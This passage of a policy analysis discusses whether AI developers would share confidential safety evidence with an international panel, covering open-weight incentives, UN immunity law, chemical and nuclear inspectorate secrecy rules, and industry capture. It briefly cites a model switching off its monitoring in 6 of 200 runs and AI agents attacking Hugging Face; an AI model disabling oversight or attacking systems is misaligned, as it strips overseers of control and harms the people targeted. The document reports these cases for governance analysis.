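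DeepSeek's score may be out of date, because the Index covers models from the first half of 2025 and the researchers gathered most of their information before DeepSeek's *Nature* paper appeared. They also counted only public information, so a company could score zero and still be willing to answer a panel in confidence. Zhipu, however, did not reply to the researchers' invitation.

### Less to lose, less to gain and more to fear

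Sharing confidential evidence about a model carries less commercial risk once the developer has published its weights. Rivals can already run the model, measure it and build on it, so they would learn little from a leaked test score. The training method and data are still worth protecting, particularly if the developer plans to use them again.

The reputational reward shrinks too, because outsiders publish results whether or not the developer cooperates. If outside tests settle half of an open developer's score in the earlier calculation, which used scores from 0 to 100, only the other 50 points are in doubt. The developer still discloses when its score exceeds twice the disclosure cost, but only its score on those 50 points now counts toward that threshold.

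| Developer | Points in doubt | Disclosure cost | Share that discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 100 | 20 | 60% |
| Open, with the same cost | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| Open, with half the cost | 50 | 10 | 60% |
| Open, with half the cost and 15 points for fear of new limits | 50 | 25 | None |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a lower commercial cost can make up for the smaller reward, and that a new fear can then outweigh both.

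Open-weight developers have good reason to fear that sharing evidence would lead governments to restrict their releases. If a closed developer learns that its model helps with biological weapons, it can add a filter, ban users or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An open developer can only stop distributing the weights, which does nothing about existing copies. A government that takes the evidence seriously would therefore want to act before the next release, probably against every open developer whose models are equally capable. Evidence shared by DeepSeek, for example, might lead to restrictions on Alibaba as well.

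American policy currently favours open developers. In August 2026 the Trump administration told companies it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. But Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had also told industry executives they were considering extending the scheme to open models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the exemption, arguing that identical checks would create paperwork without giving equal protection. Mozilla says Washington also considered banning open models that summer but decided against it. A company that already has an exemption will not be eager to supply evidence that might end it.

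Some evidence would help the case for open release. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. According to AISI, open models also let organizations run them without sending data to the developer, and let researchers do safety work that requires the weights. A panel that relies mainly on government hacking tests will learn much more about the dangers of open models than about these uses. An open-weight developer might therefore share evidence of benefits first, and a panel should ask for the unfavourable results at the same time.

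### Meta's changes of policy

Meta's Llama models made it the best-known American supporter of open weights, and in 2023 it ranked first in the Transparency Index. Its score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 after it released Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical report. Stricter criteria presumably explain some of the drop, but Meta had also begun to publish less about its models while still releasing their weights.

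In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. A panel that wanted to test it would have needed Meta's permission, as it would with OpenAI. But Meta could see how people used the model, so it had better incident logs to share than it had for downloaded copies of Llama.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters, can run on a computer with one consumer graphics card, and comes with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the company's top model. He argued that a small number of companies should not control superintelligence.

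Publishing a model's weights makes it less risky to share evidence about that model, but less so for a developer that also has closed models. Glimmer's training records, for example, might reveal methods that Meta also uses for its closed models. Meta would probably share Glimmer's test results more readily than details of how the model was trained. A panel should agree with Meta on which models a request covers.

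Zuckerberg has also promised a new release process in which Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria. If Meta does this, it will have to write the criteria down and presumably record whether each model met them. A panel could ask for those documents. Unlike any test of the weights, they would show what level of danger Meta considers too high for a model it cannot take back.

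### What answering costs a smaller company

A small developer with nothing to hide may still decline to share evidence because it lacks the staff time. When the Index's researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, only seven agreed to prepare a report, and one of the others said its team was too busy. Participants had four weeks, or up to six on request, to address 100 items.

If a panel's request takes two engineers and a lawyer six weeks, it uses 18 weeks of staff time. A company with 20 people in safety and legal roles, each working 46 weeks a year, would spend about 2% of their year on it. A company with two such people would spend about 20%, and might have to delay its next release.

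Mistral's low score in the Index is weak evidence of how it documents its open models, because the Index scored Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. The score fell from 55 to 18, and Mistral disclosed none of the 34 items on data, computing power and other inputs. Mistral also submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. It may have lacked the staff, or it may have decided to disclose less.

AI21 Labs is much smaller than Meta but scored more than twice as high, so size alone does not explain the scores. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

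AI agents could also make the work cheaper. For six companies that did not submit reports, the researchers and an AI agent each searched public documents. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 items per company and missed information on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its findings. A small developer could use a similar agent to search its own files, though a lawyer would still have to read everything before the developer shared it.

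A panel could help open-weight developers by accepting documents in their existing form. The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from some of its documentation requirements, so a small European developer may have fewer documents ready than a closed competitor. The panel might then ask it only for its final pre-release test results and a page on how it filtered dangerous data.

### Whether releasing the weights is enough

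Supporters of open release can argue that it already meets any duty to disclose. Even a developer's harshest critics can test an open model as often as they like, and they test the same model that everyone else uses. A closed developer chooses its evaluators, negotiates what they may publish and can change the model after they leave. Open release also lets outside experts check the honesty classifiers that the UN Panel discussed without the developer's help. The reviews of GLM-5.2 are hard to dismiss as public relations, since Z.ai had no say in them.

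This argument is strong for the finished model, and a panel should give open developers credit for it, but it is much weaker for what happened before release. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that the model could not have seen in training. CAISI could expose the overstatement this way, but only Z.ai can say whether questions from the public tests had entered its training data. No company in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed such overlap.

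Open testing also leaves the work to whoever has the staff and computers to do it. CAISI and AISI can repeat tests that the developer may already have run, but most countries and the UN Panel cannot. Full disclosure is possible, and Mozilla notes that a public consortium in Switzerland released a model together with its data and training code. But the consortium had no investors who expected it to protect a commercial advantage.

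The most valuable evidence from an open-weight developer would be its test results from shortly before release, when it could still filter the training data again, publish a smaller model or keep the weights private. These results would also be the hardest for a panel to keep confidential. If they showed that a model due for release the following week gave serious help with biological weapons, the panel's members would have to break their promise of confidentiality or stay silent about a danger that nobody could later undo. A panel would need an agreed exception for warning governments. Before sending anything, the developer would want to know exactly when the panel could use that exception.

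## Can an international body keep a company's secrets?

A developer will also want to know what it can do if someone discloses its information outside the exceptions it agreed with the panel. It could sue a contractor such as METR. It mostly could not sue the United Nations, which has privileges and immunities, legal protections that keep an international organization, its archives and its experts largely out of reach of national courts. But the same protections would keep the developer's opponents from getting the files it sends.

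### What UN immunity protects

Most of these protections come from the United Nations' *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities* (1946), which the United States, China and most other countries have joined. Section 2 gives the UN immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives it in a particular case. Even after a waiver, nobody can seize UN property to enforce a judgment. Section 4 makes the UN's archives inviolable, so no court or official may search them or order the UN to hand them over. The section covers documents the UN holds as well as those it owns, so it would protect a developer's test report in the UN's possession.

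For an American company, inviolable archives mainly protect what the Panel writes. The hospital that wanted the engineer's memo could not subpoena the UN's copy, or Panel members' notes and emails about it, but it could still get the memo from the developer.

A Chinese developer would gain more from the UN's legal immunity than an American one. An American court may struggle to get documents out of Hangzhou, so without immunity the UN's copy in New York would be the easiest one to reach. Immunity would also mean that Commerce Department officials who wanted to know which chips had trained a model could not legally demand the training log from the UN.

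Inviolability does not prevent theft, however. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of servers at the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna, and the UN did not disclose the attack until The New Humanitarian, a news agency, reported it in January 2020. The protection may also end once a document is public. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that courts could in principle admit as evidence an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, even though diplomatic archives are also inviolable.

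If someone inside the UN leaks a developer's secrets, the UN's immunity prevents the developer from suing it in an ordinary court. Section 29 requires the UN to provide another way to settle contract disputes and similar private claims, and UN contracts usually provide for arbitration. But courts have been unwilling to enforce this duty. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation. A US federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN remained immune even if it had offered the victims no way to settle their claims. A developer with a signed arbitration clause would be in a better position than the Haitian victims, who had no contract with the UN.

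### What *Jam v. IFC* changed

A developer's lawyers may have read that international organizations lost their absolute immunity in the United States in 2019. That year, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, a case about the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, which gives these organizations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but a 1976 law narrowed it. The journal note *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019) explains that the 1976 law follows the "restrictive" theory, under which people can sue a foreign state over matters such as its commercial activities.

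The plaintiffs were farmers, fishermen and villagers near a power plant in Gujarat, India. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Immunity of International Organizations* (2019), they sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, for financing the plant, which they said had caused pollution. The Supreme Court had to decide whether "same immunity" meant the immunity governments had in 1945 or the immunity they have now. It chose the immunity they have now. *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (Perkins and Pei, 2019) describes the ruling as a reversal of decades of precedent. The plaintiffs still lost, because lower courts later found that their case was essentially about conduct in India.

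The *Jam* ruling interpreted the 1945 Act, but the UN is also protected by the 1946 Convention, which does not tie its immunity to that of foreign governments. Freshfields' *Supreme Court limits immunity of international organizations* (2019) notes that the ruling does not affect immunities in an organization's charter, so the UN may remain largely immune.

*Jam* would matter more for a new international AI body whose founding treaty said little about immunity. A developer might be able to sue such a body in America for breaking a confidentiality agreement, if a judge regarded the agreement as commercial. The 1945 Act also makes archives inviolable, and *Jam* did not change that. In theory, this would suit a developer better than the UN's position, because the developer might be able to sue over a leak, while its opponents still couldn't subpoena the body's files. But the Act only covers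 organizations that the United States takes part in and the president has designated, and the present administration seems unlikely to join an international AI body.

No international organization runs the International AI Safety Report. Documents that a developer gave its British secretariat would fall under British law, including the Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions for trade secrets and for information received in confidence.

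### The secrecy rules that already bind the UN Panel

Section 22 of the 1946 Convention protects "experts on missions" for the UN. They have immunity for what they say, write and do in the course of the mission, even after it ends, and their papers are inviolable. The Panel's 40 members very probably qualify, because the UN General Assembly appointed them. The Assembly's resolution creating the Panel does not use the term, but under the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), people can be experts on mission without a contract if a UN organ designates them to carry out functions for it, as with members of the International Law Commission.

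The International Court of Justice advised in 1989 that this protection also applies in an expert's own country. In theory, China is therefore not allowed to search a Chinese member's Panel papers. But China joined the Convention with a reservation to the clause that sends disputes to that court, so the protection would be hard to enforce there.

Experts on mission must refuse instructions from governments. They may not give anyone non-public information they learned through their position, or use it for their own or anyone else's gain, and the duty of secrecy continues after they leave. Panel members therefore seem to have secrecy obligations already, although the resolution contains none.

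A developer's lawyer would still object to the exceptions. Under the regulations, experts may disclose information "as appropriate in the normal course of their duties". A Panel member's main duty is to help write a public report, so she could argue that publishing a company's test result was part of her job. Any other disclosure requires permission from whoever appointed the expert. For the Panel, this is the General Assembly, whose 193 member governments seem unlikely to vote on whether to release details of a jailbreak.

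A smaller issue is that the Panel's secretariat includes people from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, according to the United Nations. These agencies have their immunities under a separate 1947 treaty, which the United States has not joined, so a cautious developer would ask the UN itself to hold the files.

### One leaked report, step by step

A developer could give the UN a 30-page description of its biological-weapons filter under a signed agreement. A Panel member who wants a second opinion could then email the file to a former student who works for a rival company, and the student could give it to his manager.

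The developer first has to prove where the file came from. The best evidence is probably in the UN's email logs, which are part of its inviolable archives. The UN can choose to hand them over, but no judge can make it do so.

An expert who leaked a company's secrets would face light discipline from the United Nations. The only sanctions in the official commentary on the UN regulations are ending the expert's assignment and admonishing her. If she has already left, the commentary suggests putting a note on her file so that the UN does not engage her again. Her university might treat the leak more seriously.

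If a developer sues a Panel member in her home country for leaking its file, she must tell the Secretary-General, who alone decides for the UN whether she has immunity and whether to waive it. He is very unlikely to treat selling the file as part of her mission. Asking a colleague for technical advice looks much more like Panel work, so a member who carelessly leaked the file that way may be better protected than one who sold it. Under section 23, he must waive immunity when it would impede justice and the waiver would not harm the UN's interests, but a company cannot appeal his decision.

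National courts have limited room to disagree with the UN Secretary-General about whether an expert was acting as part of a UN mission. In the 1990s, companies in Malaysia sued a UN expert for defamation over a magazine interview about the country's judges. The Secretary-General found that the expert had spoken as part of his mission, but Malaysian courts let the first case go ahead. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that courts may set aside such a finding only for "the most compelling reasons". It added that the UN might have to pay for harm its agents cause, though claimants would have to use the settlement procedures under section 29 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations.

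The former student and his employer have no immunity. The developer's best legal remedy is to sue them under trade-secret law, because a court can forbid the rival to use the description and can award damages.

An arbitrator could order the UN to pay compensation only if the agreement allowed it. Section 29 requires procedures for claims against the UN and against officials with immunity, but does not mention experts. The General Assembly also told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", which presumably leaves no money for damages.

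Compensation would also help the developer less than limiting the number of readers. Suppose the leak costs the developer $50 million and each reader has a 0.5% chance of causing it, the same guess as before. The expected loss is about $9.1 million if all 40 members read the report and about $1.2 million if five do, so limiting the readers to five saves about $7.9 million. With 40 readers, a UN promise to pay $5 million after any leak would be worth about $0.9 million.

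### How the chemical weapons inspectors do it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, so it regularly handles company secrets. Its main secrecy rules are in the Confidentiality Annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they bind member states as well as the inspectors.

A state can designate information it gives the OPCW as confidential. The OPCW then classifies it as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to the damage a leak would do. Staff read only what they need for their work, and each signs a secrecy agreement that lasts five years after the job ends. The OPCW gives a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state.

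The treaty also lets a host state withhold some secrets from inspectors. When another state demands an inspection, the rules on managed access allow the host to cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. The host may also limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn what else the sample contains. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

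A panel could use this method for AI tests. In the earlier example, where a model switched off its monitoring in 6 of 200 runs, the panel could write a short program to count such runs. The developer could then run it on the logs while a panel expert watched. The panel would receive the count but not the logs. The expert would need a way to check that the developer had supplied all 200 runs.

If secrets leak, the OPCW's Director-General investigates, can discipline staff, and may waive their immunity in serious cases. The OPCW's *Recommendations for procedures to be followed in case of breaches* (2019) contains further steps that member states agreed on for proven and alleged breaches. A separate Confidentiality Commission has 20 members who serve two-year terms. According to the OPCW, it considers disputes over breaches that involve member states and the organization, so a company would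 need its government to bring the case. The commission has had detailed rules since at least 2013 (OPCW, *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission*) and practised on a simulated dispute in 2018, but no real dispute is publicly known to have reached it.

The annex expressly frees the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. The US Congress partly filled this gap in 1998 by letting companies sue the American government for losses that OPCW inspectors cause. It also barred samples from leaving the country for analysis. These protections helped make inspection tolerable for the chemical industry. No American law gives AI developers anything similar.

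The treaty's secrecy rules have not prevented hacking attempts or leaks. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom they had caught trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car. The next year, internal documents about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. The OPCW's investigators concluded that two former inspectors had breached their secrecy obligations. Both had disagreed with the official account of the attack.

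Neither incident is known to have exposed a company's trade secrets. But the second suggests a risk for an AI panel, because a member who thinks her colleagues are hiding a danger may feel entitled to leak the evidence. A formal way to record dissent and an agreed exception for urgent warnings would give her an alternative.

### What has leaked from the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its statute forbids staff to disclose "any industrial secret" they learn through their work, and its standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, the agency can examine the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. States can also object to individual inspectors.

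The known breaches mostly concern governments, not companies. In November 2012 hackers published the contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency, taken from an old server. Iran has accused the agency of passing its scientists' names to foreign intelligence services, but has not proved this.

Leaks to the press are much more common. News agencies often quote the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran within hours of their distribution to member states. In February 2023, before the agency had told its member states, Bloomberg reported, citing diplomats, that inspectors had found uranium enriched to 84%. Diplomats have political reasons to leak such findings. The UN Panel can avoid leaks through diplomats because governments do not approve its reports, so it does not need to show them a company's documents.

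Many of the rules at these two inspectorates would work for a panel without a new treaty.

| Protection | Who uses it | Could the UN Panel adopt it without a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy agreement with each reader | OPCW | Yes |
| Levels of sensitivity | OPCW and IAEA | Yes |
| Objection to individual readers | OPCW and IAEA | Yes, in its agreement with the developer |
| Sensitive material stays with its owner | OPCW and IAEA | Yes |
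| Right to another form of proof if the owner restricts access | OPCW | No, unless the developer agrees |
| States' duty to help investigate leaks | OPCW | No |
| Public compensation for companies | US government, for OPCW inspections | Only if a national parliament provides it |

The treaty-based powers matter less to a panel that relies on voluntary contributions, because a developer that dislikes the Panel's terms can decline to share its documents. An inspectorate has to decide how much a plant may withhold because the plant cannot refuse the visit.

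### Terms a cautious developer could ask for

A developer's lawyer would probably want at least these terms in writing before the company shared anything:

1. *A contract with the UN.* The United Nations has the legal capacity to make contracts under section 1 of the 1946 Convention, and the Panel has no evident capacity of its own. The contract should confirm that Panel members are experts on mission.
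2. *Few readers, all named.* The developer should get 30 days to object to any of them. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The recusal rules that Tucker and colleagues propose for protecting the Panel's independence could also keep these members away from competitors' files.
3. *A personal promise.* Each reader should sign a secrecy agreement that covers notes, drafts and memory.
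4. *No unnecessary copies.* Readers should see the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices and the rest on a UN system, never in a university email account.
5. *A definition of normal duties.* The contract should say what the Panel may publish, which passages the developer may ask it to remove, and how the report will show that something is missing.
6. *A narrow exception for warnings.* It should state which dangers qualify, who decides, whom the Panel may tell and how much notice the developer gets.
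7. *Help after a leak.* The UN should notify the developer within days, share the relevant logs and decide quickly whether to waive immunity.
8. *Arbitration.* The contract should name the arbitrators' rules and a fixed sum for a proven breach.

The UN would probably resist promising to waive its immunity or to compensate developers for leaks. A general promise to waive immunity would fit badly with a Convention under which the UN waives it case by case, so the developer may have to accept a deadline for deciding whether to waive it. Promising AI companies compensation for a leak would also be awkward for the UN after it refused to compensate cholera victims.

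The fourth term makes the others less important. If a Panel expert reads the filter description in the developer's office and takes away only a page of agreed findings, the UN never holds the document that a rival would want. The expert could still repeat what she remembers, but she could not accidentally email the 30-page document to a former student. Her colleagues, however, would have to trust her reading of a document they had not seen. Sending two experts from different countries would make that easier while adding only one reader.

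## Does taking part give companies too much influence?

An expert who reads files in a developer's office sees only what the developer chooses to show. That may be why the developer agrees to the visit, but critics would say it gives the company too much control. They worry about capture, which means that an assessment serves the industry it examines instead of the public. A developer may also share evidence because legislators might adopt its definitions, and critics would call that capture too.

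### How a company can shape a report

A company can shape a panel's findings without lying or paying anyone. A developer might run ten tests of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, get seven reassuring results and three alarming ones, and send the panel only the reassuring ones. Every document would be genuine, but the panel would reach the wrong conclusion.

Companies can also influence the wording, as authors or as reviewers. A reviewer who knows the model well might correct a mistake in the draft. She might also ask to change "helps novices" to "may help some novices in limited settings", and enough changes like this could make an alarming finding sound routine.

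Donors may influence a panel without asking for anything, because staff who depend on their money can guess which findings would annoy them. Gifts in kind carry the same risk. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that a proposed UN fund for spreading AI would deepen countries' dependence on large technology firms if those firms supplied the computing power and expertise. A panel that borrowed a developer's computers to check the developer's claims would similarly depend on that developer.

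Companies' influence is hardest to notice when it affects which questions a panel can answer. In September 2026 the UN Panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face attack. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticize the brief for treating the attack mainly as a failure of the model. They argue that the company secured and supervised its test badly, and would have preferred more about legal liability and less about technical fixes.

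The brief cites METR's investigation, but OpenAI had kept its safeguards out of that investigation, so a panel relying on it would have had much more to say about the agents than about the company's decisions. This is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI admitted in its own report that it had missed warning signs. The criticism is also somewhat overstated, since the passages that Tucker and colleagues quote mention "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" and discuss civil liability as a way to make companies pay for unsafe activity.

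Definitions can also limit which questions get asked. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this leaves out the people who build them. A 2019 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, did refer to "human-defined objectives". Nothing suggests that a company wrote the Panel's wording, and Salvaggio credits the report for attributing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions in another passage.

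### Industry engineers on the ozone panel

Company experts have helped write international assessments, sometimes with good results. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a Technology and Economic Assessment Panel that tells governments where industry can replace those chemicals. Many members of its specialist committees have been engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals.

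These engineers knew things that had not appeared in any journal. In the late 1980s electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, and many people doubted that anything else would work. Engineers from AT&T, Northern Telecom and other firms tried alternatives and shared which ones cleaned well enough. Fire-protection specialists on another committee found that firefighting caused only a small share of the emissions of halons, the gases in some extinguishers, and that leaks, tests and training caused much of the rest. The specialists also found that recycled halon could cover the essential uses. In 1992 governments agreed to end halon production in developed countries from 1994, two years earlier than for most CFCs.

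Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that companies cooperated partly because they benefited from solving technical problems together. They also faced legal limits they would have to meet anyway.

Governments gave the ozone panel a code of conduct in 1996 and tightened the rules in 2012. Members serve in a personal capacity, may not profit from non-public information they learn through the work, and must declare their interests every year. The treaty's secretariat publishes the declarations, and a member with a conflict may have to withdraw from a discussion. The panel only gives advice, so governments still decide which chemicals to ban and which uses to exempt.

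These rules did not prevent every dispute. The committee on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilize soil, included people with ties to the gas's makers and users, and members disagreed for years about how good the alternatives were. Developed countries were due to stop using the gas in 2005, but governments let the United States use more than a third as much that year as it had in 1991, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. American farm politics probably influenced this decision more than the committee's membership did.

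An AI panel could not simply copy the ozone panel. If an electronics firm exaggerated how well a solvent worked, other firms could test it themselves, but nobody outside an AI developer can repeat a test on an unreleased model without the developer's help. Many of the ozone panel's engineers also worked for the chemical industry's customers, who needed a substitute. The closest equivalents in AI are the banks, hospitals and software makers that use the models. Asking them to write about the failures they have seen would carry less risk of undue influence than asking the developers.

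### Two conclusions about glyphosate

Two groups linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) reached different conclusions about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup. In March 2015, 17 experts at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In May 2016 the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), which the WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concluded that glyphosate in people's diets was unlikely to cause cancer. Only the JMPR had accepted unpublished company studies.

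IARC accepts only published studies and public official documents, while the JMPR also read unpublished studies that manufacturers had produced to get their products approved. The difference was smaller in practice than these rules suggest, because regulators had already published summaries of some company experiments and IARC used those summaries. IARC set aside other company experiments, which were summarized in a 2015 review article, because the article gave too little detail to evaluate them.

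The two groups also answered different questions. IARC asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all, including in workers who spray it, while the JMPR asked about the traces left in food. They could both be right, but the difference in questions cannot explain the whole dispute. In November 2015 the European Food Safety Authority, which also had the company studies, asked much the same question as IARC and found a cancer hazard unlikely.

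The company studies seem to have mattered most on genetic damage, one of the ways a chemical can cause cancer. In 2019, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, compared IARC's review with one by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency had relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99% of which found no damage. About 70% of the published studies that IARC relied on did find damage. This gap does not prove that companies hid bad results. Journals may prefer studies that find damage, and many of the published studies tested commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while the company studies mostly tested pure glyphosate.

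Differences in evidence therefore explain part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. The main studies of people were public, and IARC and the JMPR both read them. Regulators and IARC also drew different conclusions from some of the same mouse tumours.

IARC's rule of accepting only published work excluded independent evidence as well as company evidence. Aaron Blair, who chaired its glyphosate group, knew of newer, unpublished results from a large, government-funded American study of pesticide users that showed no link with cancer. According to a 2017 Reuters report, he testified that these results would have made IARC's classification less likely. Companies can also influence published work. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, partly because documents from lawsuits suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write it without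 credit.

Critics of each conclusion also attacked the people who reached it. *The Guardian* reported in May 2016 that the JMPR's chairman, Alan Boobis, held an unpaid senior post at the International Life Sciences Institute, which received $500,000 from Monsanto in 2012. The JMPR had collected declarations of interest from its experts and identified no conflicts. Soon after IARC's classification, Christopher Portier, who had advised its group, became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. IARC had admitted him as an "invited specialist", a role for people with useful knowledge and a possible conflict. He could answer questions but not draft the evaluation or vote on it. Monsanto had an observer at the meeting, under similar limits.

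### Company ties in the AI assessments

The International AI Safety Report gives companies a role somewhat like that of IARC's specialists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. They also list about 30 civil society reviewers, although one, India's NASSCOM, is a technology trade association. The writing team used the reviewers' comments only "where appropriate", and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility.

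No member of the writing team lists a frontier developer as an employer. One worked at Apollo Research, which has since agreed to evaluate OpenAI's models. The separate list of informal reviewers omits affiliations but includes Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and James Manyika of Google. The report does not appear to include the reviewers' comments. The climate panel publishes such comments with its authors' replies. If the AI report did the same, readers could see whether the writers softened a finding after a developer complained.

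The UN Panel goes further by including company employees among its authors. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. No panel member lists OpenAI or Anthropic as their employer.

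These posts are public, but shareholdings, consulting fees and research grants are not. A June 2025 draft of the Panel's terms (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones. The UN General Assembly's final resolution requires members to disclose, at nomination and afterwards, interests that "may affect impartiality or independence". This probably includes potential conflicts but not merely perceived ones. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it has no rule on when a member must withdraw.

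In their July critique, Tucker and colleagues noted that the Panel had not published its members' declarations of interests. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a committee review declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing each member's interests and creating a committee that can make members withdraw.

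Tucker and colleagues also report that the Panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group that eBay's founder set up. The Panel named them without giving amounts or conditions. The resolution calls for "full transparency" about contributions, and a list of names is a rather narrow interpretation of that.

On 25 September, the newspaper investigation *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

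At least one such tie appears in other records. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by *The Guardian*. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, quoted the disclosure in an article criticizing the newspaper. The disclosure did not give the size of the investment. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a safety non-profit. Its first donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

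None of this shows that a donor changed a finding. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the missing details were "not evidence of capture". Omidyar has also given money to Tech Policy Press, which published their article, so Omidyar's grants evidently don't prevent criticism of a project it funds. LawZero's donors mostly support work on the dangers of AI. If they influenced the Panel, they might push it towards catastrophic risk, which Tucker and colleagues already think gets too much attention. A developer would not necessarily welcome that influence.

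The United Nations says the duty to disclose and the members' personal capacity help keep the Panel impartial, and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The Panel also exercised "full discretion" over its report, which represents a broad consensus, so members do not have to endorse every detail. The Panel's conduct so far gives some support to this defence. In its preliminary report, it warned about the concentration of AI in a few companies, and in its first brief it examined an embarrassing failure at one of them. Ressa said in the United Nations announcement that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

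A job at an AI company can still make a member's statements hard to judge. When asked on 21 September about a former Anthropic employee who had warned that AI could kill everyone, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A listener could reasonably wonder whether she was speaking as a Panel member or as a Google DeepMind executive. But Bengio and Ressa, who don't work for AI companies, also argued for a calmer debate at the same event, so her view need not come from her job.

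### Exclude companies, question them or let them write

Critics who want to exclude companies entirely can point to the WHO's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. It was adopted after cigarette makers had misled the public about cancer for decades. If the Panel took nothing from developers and gave them no seats, nobody could accuse them of writing its conclusions.

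However, developers would keep much of their influence over the Panel's evidence, because the Panel would still depend on what they chose to publish. Their executives would also still meet governments elsewhere. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* reports that the UN and its telecommunications agency created a separate commission whose members include Anthropic's Jack Clark, Microsoft's Brad Smith and the heads of Amazon and Nvidia. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that several developers attended the G7 summit in June.

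Excluding developers would also remove one of their reasons to share evidence. In the earlier calculation, the proportion of developers that share it would fall from 80% to 60% if they lost the chance to help write the definitions. The proportion might fall further if they also could not correct a panel that had misread their data.

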